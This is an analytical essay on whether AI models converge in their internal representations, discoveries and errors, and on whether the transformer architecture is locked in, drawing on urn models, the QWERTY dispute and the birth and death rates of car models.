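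After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in global measures such as CKA disappeared. Models still tended to match in which inputs they placed near each other, even between vision and language, but not in the distances between those neighbors. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast is hard to interpret. This leaves a narrower claim than the original, that larger models increasingly agree on which inputs are similar.

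A further measure, information imbalance, can show that one network retains information that another discards, because its value can change when the two networks are swapped. The researcher finds each input's nearest neighbor in network A, looks up that neighbor's rank by closeness in network B, averages the ranks and multiplies by 2/N, where N is the number of inputs. The result is near 0 if A's nearest neighbors are also nearest in B, and near 1 if their ranks in B are random. With 10,000 images, an average rank of 1,000 gives 0.2.

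*Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) compares four vision models. Layers at similar depths were generally the most alike, which is consistent with convergence, but the models' final representations differed with their training goals. Two models trained to classify images discarded much of the information about color, edges and texture in their late layers. A model trained to predict the next pixel kept that information, but lost much of its grouping by meaning after the middle layers.

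### Untrained networks and traces of history

Usama and Chang (2026) found in *Convergence Without Understanding* that language models from several families were less alike after training than with random weights. On 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, the models' average CKA, a measure of how similar their internal representations are, was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. If learning about the world made networks alike, training should have raised that figure.

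Part of this gap may come from the measure. Random networks are more likely to spread inputs out evenly, which inflates CKA, while training concentrates the variation in fewer directions. But neighbor overlap, which doesn't have this problem, also fell from 0.592 in untrained models to 0.435 in trained ones, or from about three shared neighbors out of each problem's nearest five to about two.

Usama and Chang conclude that models start out similar because they share an architecture, and that training drives them apart. This seems right for total similarity, but it doesn't refute the Platonic hypothesis. Untrained networks may agree because problems with the same words produce similar numbers in any transformer. If training replaced this agreement about words with a smaller amount of agreement about meaning, total similarity would still fall. The result shows that a high similarity score between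 two trained models is weak evidence of learned convergence unless the researcher subtracts the similarity that comes from their shared architecture.

Their other results suggest that models' internal representations are more alike when reading a problem than when solving it. CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before a model's internal state begins to reveal whether it will answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after. Models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on those most of them solved (0.830). This second gap is less certain because it varied by subject. It averaged only about 0.02 within the four subjects, so some of the overall 0.067 gap probably reflects which subjects were hard.

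Mathematics reversed the pattern, with a CKA of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to use similar ones. They came up with this explanation after seeing the result, but the result is what convergence should produce, and the explanation predicts the same pattern in formal logic.

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested whether further training erases the effects of different training histories. Pairs of small networks started with identical weights and learned to recognize handwritten digits. One network in each pair learned 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same order.

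In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their representations still differed by 0.139, measured as one minus the average CKA of two layers, and they disagreed on about 3% of the test images. In a longer run with five pairs, the difference in representations was 0.190 after 50,000 updates of shared training. It also persisted when both networks had seen all ten digits from the start and only the order of upright and rotated images differed.

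A difference of 0.139 still leaves a CKA of 0.861, so the networks were far more alike than not. They were also tiny compared with a language model. Simple classifiers trained on the two networks' representations did about equally well when they had enough labeled examples, so both networks had kept the information the task required. Still, networks can perform equally well and differ internally. Such differences are useful for reconstructing family trees because they are traces of history that training did not erase.

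### Two companies and the same theorems

On two occasions in late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the same mathematical result on the same day. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that on 26 October both said their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them.

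On 23 November, both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, a result about how hard it is to calculate a number called the permanent. For a two-by-two table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this change of signs makes a big difference for large tables. The number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the determinant grows as a fixed power of the table's size, while the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power.

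The shared conclusion of Anthropic's and OpenAI's proofs that VP≠VNP is no evidence of convergence, because any correct proof would reach it. The methods are more informative. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives each proof's lower bound on the work needed to compute the permanent of an n-by-n table. Anthropic's bound grows as the exponential of (log n)^(4/3) and OpenAI's as the exponential of (log n)^(5/4), so the proofs are not copies of each other. A Chinese news report, 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, describes them as similar in some ideas and different at some key steps.

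The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases like these in 1922, including calculus and the telephone, and argued that inventions become nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that such lists often group different inventions under one name. Treating two proofs with different bounds as the same result is a mild example.

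Chance can also make multiple discoveries common. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples. On average, about 368 apples are chosen by exactly one man, 264 by two or more, and 368 by nobody. More than 40% of the chosen apples are therefore multiple discoveries, although no particular apple was certain to be found.

With two companies, the share of duplicated results gives an estimate of how inevitable they were. If each company independently solves a given problem with probability q, the share of solved problems that both solve is

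q / (2 − q)

If two companies each have an independent probability q of finding a result, the expected share of discovered results that both find is 5% when q is 0.1, a third when q is 0.5 and 82% when q is 0.9. Two famous duplicates aren't enough to estimate q, because we also need to count the results that only one company found, such as OpenAI's exponent of 9/4 for matrix multiplication. That count would still miss cases where a company would have duplicated a result but stopped work when its rival published.

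Companies choose when to publish, so the close timing is less remarkable than it looks. If two companies each found a proof on a random day in the same 60-day period, they would finish within ten days of each other 31% of the time and within one day about 3% of the time. Same-day announcements therefore suggest that one company's release prompted the other's, or that both held results back. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the company's model found the algorithm on 16 October, ten days before the announcement. OpenAI released its VP ≠ VNP result a few hours after Anthropic released its own, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

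The companies were independent only in a limited sense. Anthropic states that its model needed no human input to find the core algorithm and calls OpenAI's work independent and concurrent. But Anthropic's paper lists 92 references, including recent work on the links between multiplying arrays of numbers and solving hard search problems, and OpenAI's model could have learned from the same publications. Both companies train large transformers to reason, and both use Lean to check their proofs. Some of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and both companies had commercial reasons to choose famous problems.

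A rumor could also have helped. Most experts believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so researchers who heard that a rival had refuted it would have known to look for a fast algorithm instead of a proof that none exists. There is no public evidence that this happened. The best explanation for the duplicates is that each company made the discoveries separately from shared inputs. This suggests that a third company with similar models and the same literature would probably have found the results soon, but it isn't evidence that a very different kind of AI would have.

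### Shared errors

Mistakes can help show whether models are becoming alike because they all represent the world better or because they learned from the same text. Better representations should make models agree more on right answers, but give them no special reason to agree on wrong ones. Models that learned from the same text should also share its errors.

Models sometimes share errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and all 37 missed the same 160. Each of these questions had nine wrong options. On one, every model chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 of the 37 did. Random guessing would almost never produce such agreement, but a faulty answer key could, because the models might all be right. Someone should therefore check such questions by hand before counting them as shared errors.

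Near-perfect agreement can also reveal hidden relationships. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Convergence would hardly produce such close agreement on mistakes, so common ancestry or distillation is more likely. The study also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Convergence could explain this, but so could shared training data, and accurate models may miss only the most misleading questions.

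Forecasters' errors can be correlated even without a shared bias, because surprising events make all forecasters wrong in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architectures as possible causes. Suppose, however, that each event has a 30% chance of happening and two forecasters estimate that chance with independent errors of about 20 percentage points. The outcomes contribute a variance of 0.21 to both forecasters' errors, and each one's own mistakes add 0.04, so their errors have a correlation of 0.21/0.25, or 0.84. The reported figures therefore don't show a shared bias unless they exceed the correlation among, say, human forecasters on the same questions.

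Shared errors matter most when one model checks another's work. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5%. Buying the second model from a different company may protect much less than it appears to.

### Predictions about separate developers

If the problem determines the solution, future systems from separate developers should become more alike as they improve, even when they share no weights, teacher model or training text. Commercial models aren't a clean test of this, because their developers read the same papers and collect the same web pages. Researchers could instead train pairs of models at several sizes. In half of the pairs, both models would train on the same text, and in the other half they would train on texts with no documents in common, such as Chinese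 for one model and English for the other. Researchers would then compare the models in each pair on translated sentences, apply the shuffling correction, and subtract the overlap between untrained models.

The Platonic hypothesis predicts that neighbor overlap will rise with model size in both groups. If shared inputs explain the resemblance, overlap should rise only in the pairs trained on the same text. A forecaster could predict that, in the first such experiment published by 1 December 2027, the largest pair trained on separate texts will have higher overlap than the smallest such pair. Equal or lower overlap would count against convergence. Including a pair with different architectures would help show whether any rise depends on both models being transformers.

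To test whether shared errors come from common training data, researchers could write 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, check the answers carefully, and give the questions to people and to models from companies with no known link. If the models have converged because of their training data, two models that are both wrong should choose the same wrong option more often than two people who are both wrong. People are the right baseline because some wrong options are tempting to anyone. If models agreed no more often than people, there would be little reason to attribute their shared errors to common data.

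Showing that discoveries were simultaneous requires a record of when each company found its results. Companies could agree on a list of fifty open problems and, on finding a proof, immediately publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that can later prove the file existed on that date without revealing its contents. Mathematicians could then count the duplicate results and compare the methods. If two companies each solved half of the problems but seldom the same ones, the results would be far from inevitable. Frequent duplicates would be the best evidence of convergence if their key steps differed, but would point to a shared source if they used the same unusual steps.

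## Detecting when a design has become locked in

Copying can leave an industry with one design, which may then persist because changing it costs too much. A forecaster who can detect this lock-in has good reason to predict that the next product will resemble the last. But a design also persists if it is better than its rivals, and a forecaster can't tell from market shares alone which explanation is right.

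### Urns and increasing returns

Economists trace lock-in to increasing returns to adoption, meaning a technology becomes cheaper or more useful as more people adopt it. The simplest model is an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats. Each color stands for a technology, and each added ball for a new user.

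After two draws, the urn holds one, two or three red balls, each with a probability of one-third. The share of red balls settles as the urn fills, because each new ball changes it less. But Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski (1987) explain in *Non-Linear Urn Processes* that the share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Both technologies survive, with shares decided by chance in the early draws.

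With stronger reinforcement, the draws eventually settle on a single color. Suppose that the chance of drawing a color is proportional to the square of its number of balls. If the first draw is red, the urn holds two red balls and one blue, and the next draw is red with probability 4/5. If the run of red continues, the probability rises to 9/10 and then 16/17. The product of all these probabilities, continued indefinitely, is about 0.54, so in more than half of all runs, every later draw matches the first.

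van der Hofstad, Holmes and colleagues (2014), in *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition*, give the general rule. Let the chance of drawing a color be proportional to its number of balls raised to a power α. If α is above 1, one color eventually takes every draw. If α is below 1, the colors end up with equal shares. The result changes if each draw offers only some of the colors. With five colors and a random two on offer each time, at least four keep growing even when α is above 1. A field can therefore stay varied despite strong reinforcement if each buyer compares only a few designs.

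Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, derived lock-in from buyers' choices. Half the buyers prefer technology A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose A's supporters value it 2 points above B when neither has users, and each user adds 0.1 points to a technology's value. A's supporters will switch to B once it leads by more than 20 users. If B's supporters prefer it by only 1 point, they will switch to A once it leads by more than 10. After either group switches, everyone buys the same technology. Until then, each new buyer is equally likely to choose A or B. The market locks in to A about two-thirds of the time, and lock-in to either technology takes about 230 adoptions on average. Someone who knew every buyer's preferences but not their order of arrival could calculate those odds, but couldn't predict which technology would win.

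The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose A is worth 10 to its first buyer and 0.1 more for each previous buyer, while B starts at 8 and gains 0.3 for each. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after. The 101st buyer gets 20 from A but would have got 38 from B if everyone had chosen it. A subsidy of just over 2 would have made the first buyer choose B, but after 100 people have adopted A, switching the next buyer takes more than 12. The early subsidy is much smaller, but whoever offers it must already know which technology will improve faster.

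Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, warned historians against assuming that the winning technology was superior. Gasoline cars gained a decisive lead over steam cars in North America between about 1896 and 1898. In 1970 a NASA study concluded that a steam car's engine could weigh about as much as a gasoline engine and cost no more to fuel. That is weak evidence that steam should have won, since nobody had built the improved engine for the mass market. Two technologies can share a market if their increasing returns run out, so that neither keeps improving with use. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared a market before the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton. Arthur also found that buyers who try to anticipate one another's choices can make lock-in more likely.

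### The QWERTY dispute

The most famous alleged case of harmful lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes how the inventor Christopher Sholes moved the keys out of alphabetical order to stop the typewriter's metal bars from jamming. At the start of 1880, Americans owned little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival makers were building typewriters without such bars. Some rivals used a more sensible layout, with ten letters in the main row that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without the bars began to offer QWERTY as well.

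David gives three reasons why QWERTY became locked in. First, a typist's training had to match the keyboard. Second, each additional QWERTY typist made the machines more attractive to employers, and each additional machine made the training more attractive to typists. Third, typists found it hard to relearn, while manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. David concluded that the industry had standardized "on the wrong system". His main evidence was a set of US Navy experiments from the 1940s with August Dvorak's rival keyboard, which reportedly showed that retraining paid for itself within ten days of full-time typing.

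The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this evidence in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). In the Navy report, fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak and improved from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Eighteen others practiced further on QWERTY and gained 28%. But the report compared the Dvorak typists' first and last tests, while for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that just averaging the first four tests cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half.

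Earle Strong, a professor who studied keyboards, reportedly said that Dvorak, who owned the patent on the layout, had run the Navy experiment himself. Strong's own test for the US government, in 1956, found no case for retraining typists on the Dvorak layout. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, just to regain their old speed. Dvorak's supporters have in turn accused Strong of bias.

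Even if Dvorak's keyboard is better, keeping QWERTY may be efficient. If retraining takes 100 hours and makes a typist 5% faster, the typist makes up the lost time only after about 2,100 hours of typing, or almost six years at an hour a day. If the gain is 40%, 350 hours are enough. Whether the lock-in was wasteful therefore depends on the size of the gain, which no trustworthy experiment has established.

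According to David, no employer took such a bargain because an employer who pays for training loses the benefit when the typist leaves. Typists would have kept the benefit, but would have struggled to find an employer with a Dvorak machine. Computers have since removed that obstacle by letting users change the layout in software, but few do. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient adaptations to local needs. Even if this is true, it doesn't settle whether QWERTY is still the best choice.

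QWERTY is good evidence that designs persist, but not that their persistence does harm. A critic who says that AI has locked in the wrong design needs a fair measurement of the alternative, which David lacked.

### Counting births and deaths

Paleontologists estimate how fast species appear and vanish from the dates of fossils, and the same method can show when a technology's variety is closing. The researcher records the first and last year of each design. The origination rate, λ, is the number of new designs divided by the total years that all designs spent on the market. The extinction rate, μ, is the number of disappearances divided by the same total. If the rates stay constant, n₀ designs become, on average,

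n(t) = n₀e^((λ − μ)t)

after t years.

Suppose a market averages ten designs over four years, or 40 design-years, and in that time 12 designs appear and eight disappear. The rates of appearance and disappearance are 0.30 and 0.20 per design-year. Over the next four years, the market averages 12 designs, and three appear and three disappear. Both rates fall to about 0.06, and the expected life of a design rises from five years to 16. A count of designs would not show this slowdown, because the number of designs hardly changes.

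The method assumes only that new designs arise from existing ones, so it needs no family tree and still works when designs borrow from each other or merge. Gjesfjeld, Silvestro and colleagues point out in *A quantitative workflow for modeling diversification in material culture* that variety can shrink because fewer designs appear, more disappear, or both. In their data on 22 Neolithic pottery traditions, the origination rate fell while the extinction rate rose, which looks like a field in decline. In a field that is settling on established designs, both rates should fall.

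### American cars and dominant designs

American cars show that second pattern. In *Competition and extinction explain the evolution of diversity in American automobiles*, Gjesfjeld, Chang and colleagues (2016) used an eBay parts catalog to date the production of 3,575 car and truck models, made by 172 manufacturers between 1896 and 2014. They used a program to estimate how many times the rates at which models appeared and disappeared had shifted, and when. Both rates fell about fourfold. The rate of appearance shifted in 1933 and 1984, and the rate of disappearance in 1935 and 1960. From the 1980s on, more models disappeared than appeared, but those that survived tended to last longer.

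This fits the theory of dominant designs, which William Abernathy and James Utterback developed in the 1970s. At first, makers compete with very different products. Once buyers and makers settle on one form, competition shifts to cost, factories become specialized, and radical changes become expensive. Gjesfjeld and colleagues suggest that after the Second World War, established models made short-lived experimental ones less worthwhile.

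They also tested what drove the rates by comparing competition, measured by the number of models on the market, with oil prices and yearly changes in GDP. Competition explained the rates far better. The log Bayes factor measures how much more probable the data are under one explanation than another, and values above 3 usually count as strong evidence. In favor of competition, it was about 800 against oil prices and 1,120 against GDP.

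Those numbers overstate the certainty because the car models are not independent. When General Motors closes a brand, one decision ends several models. The choice of rival explanations also matters, because the rates declined over the century and a measure with a long trend will fit them better than one that fluctuates from year to year, as GDP growth does. A simple decline over time would have been a tougher null model. The fitted extinction rate also fell as the number of car models rose, when it should have risen if crowding drove models extinct. The result is better evidence that turnover slowed as the market filled than that competition caused the slowdown.

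A fall in the number of firms doesn't prove that a dominant design has emerged, either. Klepper (2001), in *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital*, counts 272 American car makers in 1909 and nine in 1941. If a new standard design had caused the decline, its effect should have faded as the surviving firms adapted. Instead, the advantage of early entrants grew with age. Klepper attributes this to research, because a large firm can spread its cost over more cars. An improvement that costs $1 million and saves $10 a car pays for itself in a year only if the firm makes at least 100,000 cars that year. The number of AI companies could fall for the same reason while their designs stay varied.

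Model names are also an imperfect unit, because one name can cover several designs. The Chrysler Town & Country, among the longest-lived models in the 2020 study, began in 1946 as a car with wooden panels and ended in 2016 as a minivan. AI product names have the same weakness.

### Scoring the electric-car forecast

Gjesfjeld and colleagues also simulated the future of electric cars, using data on 47 models produced worldwide since 1996, of which 28 were still on sale in 2014. The estimated origination rate was 0.253 a year and the extinction rate 0.123. If these rates stayed constant, the expected number of models t years after 2014 would be 28e^(0.13t), which gives 61 in 2020, 90 in 2023 and 133 in 2026.

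The International Energy Agency counted about 370 electric car models worldwide in 2020 and nearly 590 in 2023. The constant-rate forecast was too low by a factor of six or more, and the actual count passed the 2026 forecast years early. Random births and deaths can't explain the gap, because they give the 2023 forecast a standard deviation of only about 24 models. Uncertainty in the rates widens the range, but not nearly to 590.

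The definitions differ somewhat. Gjesfjeld and colleagues refer to "hybrid and electric" cars, but their data files list only battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids, which the agency also counts. The agency may separate versions that the study combined, or include Chinese models that it missed. But to reach 370 by 2020 at the forecast's growth rate, the world would have needed about 170 models in 2014 instead of 28. After 2020 the count grew by about 17% a year, close to the forecast's 14%, so the error lies in the starting count or the first six years. Comparing the forecast with American data would hide this error. American buyers had roughly 100 plug-in models to choose from in 2023, which is close to the forecast number, but the forecast covered the whole world.

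Gjesfjeld and colleagues preferred a second forecast, in which growth slows as models compete. Their data favored constant rates, but they expected competition to appear later, as it had for gasoline cars. The second forecast predicted fewer cars than the constant-rate forecast, so it missed by more.

The method most likely failed because it assumes that new electric models arise in proportion to existing ones. Many came instead from companies that had previously made only gasoline cars. Cheaper batteries, subsidies and emission rules led those companies to make electric cars. A forecaster should therefore count the companies that could adopt a design, as well as the models that already use it.

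The study was better at predicting direction. Its 2020 successor, which covered 3,325 models from US-based companies, found that originations had slightly overtaken extinctions again, so a field that had appeared to be closing had begun to reopen within a few years. Gjesfjeld and colleagues credit electric cars and note that the earlier paper had predicted their rise. But at constant rates, the total number of American models would have fallen from 135 in 2014 to about 113 in 2026.

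### What counts as a new AI architecture

To apply the method to AI, a researcher has to choose a unit whose births and deaths can be counted. The way a model combines information from different words is a better unit than the fine-tuned model, because fine-tuned models nearly always keep their parent's architecture. The birth of each such design could be the release of the first base model above seven billion parameters to use it, and its death the release of the last, once two years have passed without another. The waiting period matters because a design that nobody has used for six months may only be between releases.

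Whether a design looks locked in depends on how finely the researcher divides the designs. If every version of attention counts as a separate design, new designs appear often, and developers still borrow parts from each other readily, as Moonshot did when it adopted DeepSeek's form of attention. If the transformer counts as one design, very few rivals have appeared at large scale. Both counts can be right, just as car models came and went while the gasoline engine stayed, so a study should report them separately.

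Hybrids make it harder to decide which models still count as transformers. The computation needed for full attention grows with the square of the text's length, so Alibaba and others replace much of it with summary layers that need less computation. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 3, both from 2025, instead limit how much earlier text many of their attention layers can use. Diffusion language models such as Mercury, also from 2025, produce many words at once, but Mercury still uses a transformer.

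In a public wager between two researchers, Jonathan Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like" model would still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027, and Sasha Rush bet that it would not. If the leading model had attention in a quarter of its layers, Frankle would win under a loose definition of "Transformer-like" but might lose under a strict one.

### The case for and against transformer lock-in

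In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker described a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers knew how to train multilayer neural networks by the 1980s, but these networks became dominant only after graphics chips, designed for video games, made training practical. AlexNet needed just two of these chips. The transformer also suits them because it processes all the words of a training text at once, mostly by multiplying matrices, while the recurrent networks it replaced had to process the words in order.

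Engineers have since built hardware and software around the transformer. Nvidia's Hopper chips, announced in 2022, include a component called the Transformer Engine, and in 2024 the start-up Etched announced a chip that runs only transformers. Programmers have spent years on software such as FlashAttention, which speeds up attention by moving less data in and out of a chip's memory. Each investment makes the transformer cheaper for the next developer to use, which is the condition for increasing returns. A new design has to compete with a transformer that has had years of tuning, and a small laboratory may never find out how well its own design would perform with the same investment.

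David's third condition, the difficulty of retraining, is much weaker in AI. Typists learned once and kept the skill for life, but developers train new base models from scratch every year or so, and each time they could choose another design. They can also change designs without discarding the old weights. In 2024 researchers converted a Llama model into a hybrid that kept a quarter of its attention layers and performed about as well as the original in chat tests.

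Several developers have built hybrid models that use full attention in only some layers, most of which would not exist if the standard transformer were completely locked in. MiniMax released a model in January 2025 with full attention in only one of every eight layers. IBM's Granite 4.0 hybrids, from October 2025, have about nine layers of a rival design called Mamba for each attention layer. Nvidia also builds hybrids, even though it sells chips with a Transformer Engine. By 2026 the approach had reached very large models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max.

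Attention itself has been harder to remove. Mistral's Codestral Mamba and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon Mamba, both from 2024, use no attention, but they have only about seven billion parameters. The institute put some attention back in Falcon-H1, a family of hybrids from 2025. MiniMax returned to full attention in every layer with its M2 model in October 2025. Its engineers said that layers that needed less compute had done worse on multi-step reasoning problems, and that the software for them was immature. The first reason suggests that attention is better, and the second is what we would expect from lock-in. We can't tell from one company's account how much each contributed.

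The most capable models add little evidence because their developers seldom publish the designs. If a leading lab had abandoned the transformer, outsiders might not know.

### Separating lock-in from quality

The urn suggests a way to measure reinforcement. Let x be the share of recent base models that use a design, and p the share of the next group that use it. Then fit

log(p / (1 − p)) = β + α log(x / (1 − x))

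where α measures how strongly popularity attracts new users and β is the design's advantage regardless of popularity. Suppose that 90% of recent models use full attention throughout. If β is 0, an α of 1 predicts that 90% of the next ones will too, and an α of 2 predicts almost 99%. But an α of 0 with a β of 2.2 also predicts 90%, and in that case the design is simply better and there is no lock-in at all.

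While the share stays near 90%, nobody can tell these explanations apart, just as nobody can tell Wright's law from Moore's law when growth is steady. The estimate needs cases where a design's popularity changed for reasons other than its quality. Separate fields could provide them, since models for speech, proteins and images started with different designs. Transformers spread to all three, which is evidence against pure luck, but the evidence is weaker because the fields share chips and software.

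Other observations would distinguish the explanations more directly.

| Observation | If the design is locked in | If it is simply better |
|---|---|---|
| A large comparison with equal tuning and custom software for each design | A rival wins, but few developers adopt it | The established design wins |
| Newcomers with their own chips and software | They choose rivals more often than established companies do | They choose the same design |
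| A rival becomes steadily cheaper | Shares barely move, then change quickly past a threshold | Shares change gradually with the cost |
| Developers who have already switched | They stay with the rival | They go back |

MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute both returned to a design, which fits the last column, but that design also had better software, so their decisions are not conclusive evidence. The equal comparison would be the most useful test. It would also be the most expensive, because a design that looks good at seven billion parameters can disappoint at several hundred billion, so the test would have to be run at the larger size.

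Lock-in can also end suddenly. *Path Dependence* explains that a railway gains more from a track gauge when more connecting railways use it. This kept the American South on its own gauge for decades. But in 1886, its railways agreed to switch together and converted about 11,500 miles of track to a nearly standard gauge in two days. In AI, signs that transformer lock-in is ending would include a leading model without attention, chipmakers dropping circuits that only transformers use, and serving software that supports rival designs from the day they are released.

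A forecaster could test for lock-in by listing, on 1 January 2027, every developer whose latest open base model above 30 billion parameters uses full attention in all its layers. Among those that release a successor by 31 December 2027, the forecaster would measure the share whose successor uses full attention in at most half of its layers. Layers that attend to only part of the context would not count as full attention. Strong lock-in and the null model that each company repeats itself both predict a share below one in ten. A share of a quarter or more would count against both. A low share would not show whether the design was locked in or merely good, so the forecaster would still need the equal comparison.

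### Whether AI that writes code makes switching cheaper

Much of the transformer's advantage is software, which AI can now write. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. It made one important routine for training Gemini 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A developer with a new architecture could use such a system to write fast code for it, work that might otherwise take a specialist months.

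But AI can also speed up the established design. AlphaEvolve sped up a version of FlashAttention by as much as 32.5%. Suppose a rival design runs at half the transformer's speed because of poor software. If AI makes both 30% faster, the rival still runs at half the transformer's speed. The gap narrows only if AI helps the neglected design more, which is plausible because nobody has made the easy improvements to it yet. However, coding models have been trained on far more transformer code than code for any rival, and may write it better. AI tools would then be another source of increasing returns for the transformer.

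Cheaper code also doesn't remove the other costs of switching designs. A company still has to pay for a large training run to learn whether a new design works at full size, and it can't change the chips it has already bought. QWERTY persisted in a similar situation, when keyboards became cheap to change but typists were still expensive to retrain.

Researchers could measure the effect by giving a coding agent a fixed budget to speed up both a transformer and an attention-free model on the same chip, then repeating the test with each new generation of agents. If the attention-free model's speed rises relative to the transformer's, AI is making it easier to switch designs. If both models speed up equally, AI is making software cheaper without making it easier to switch.
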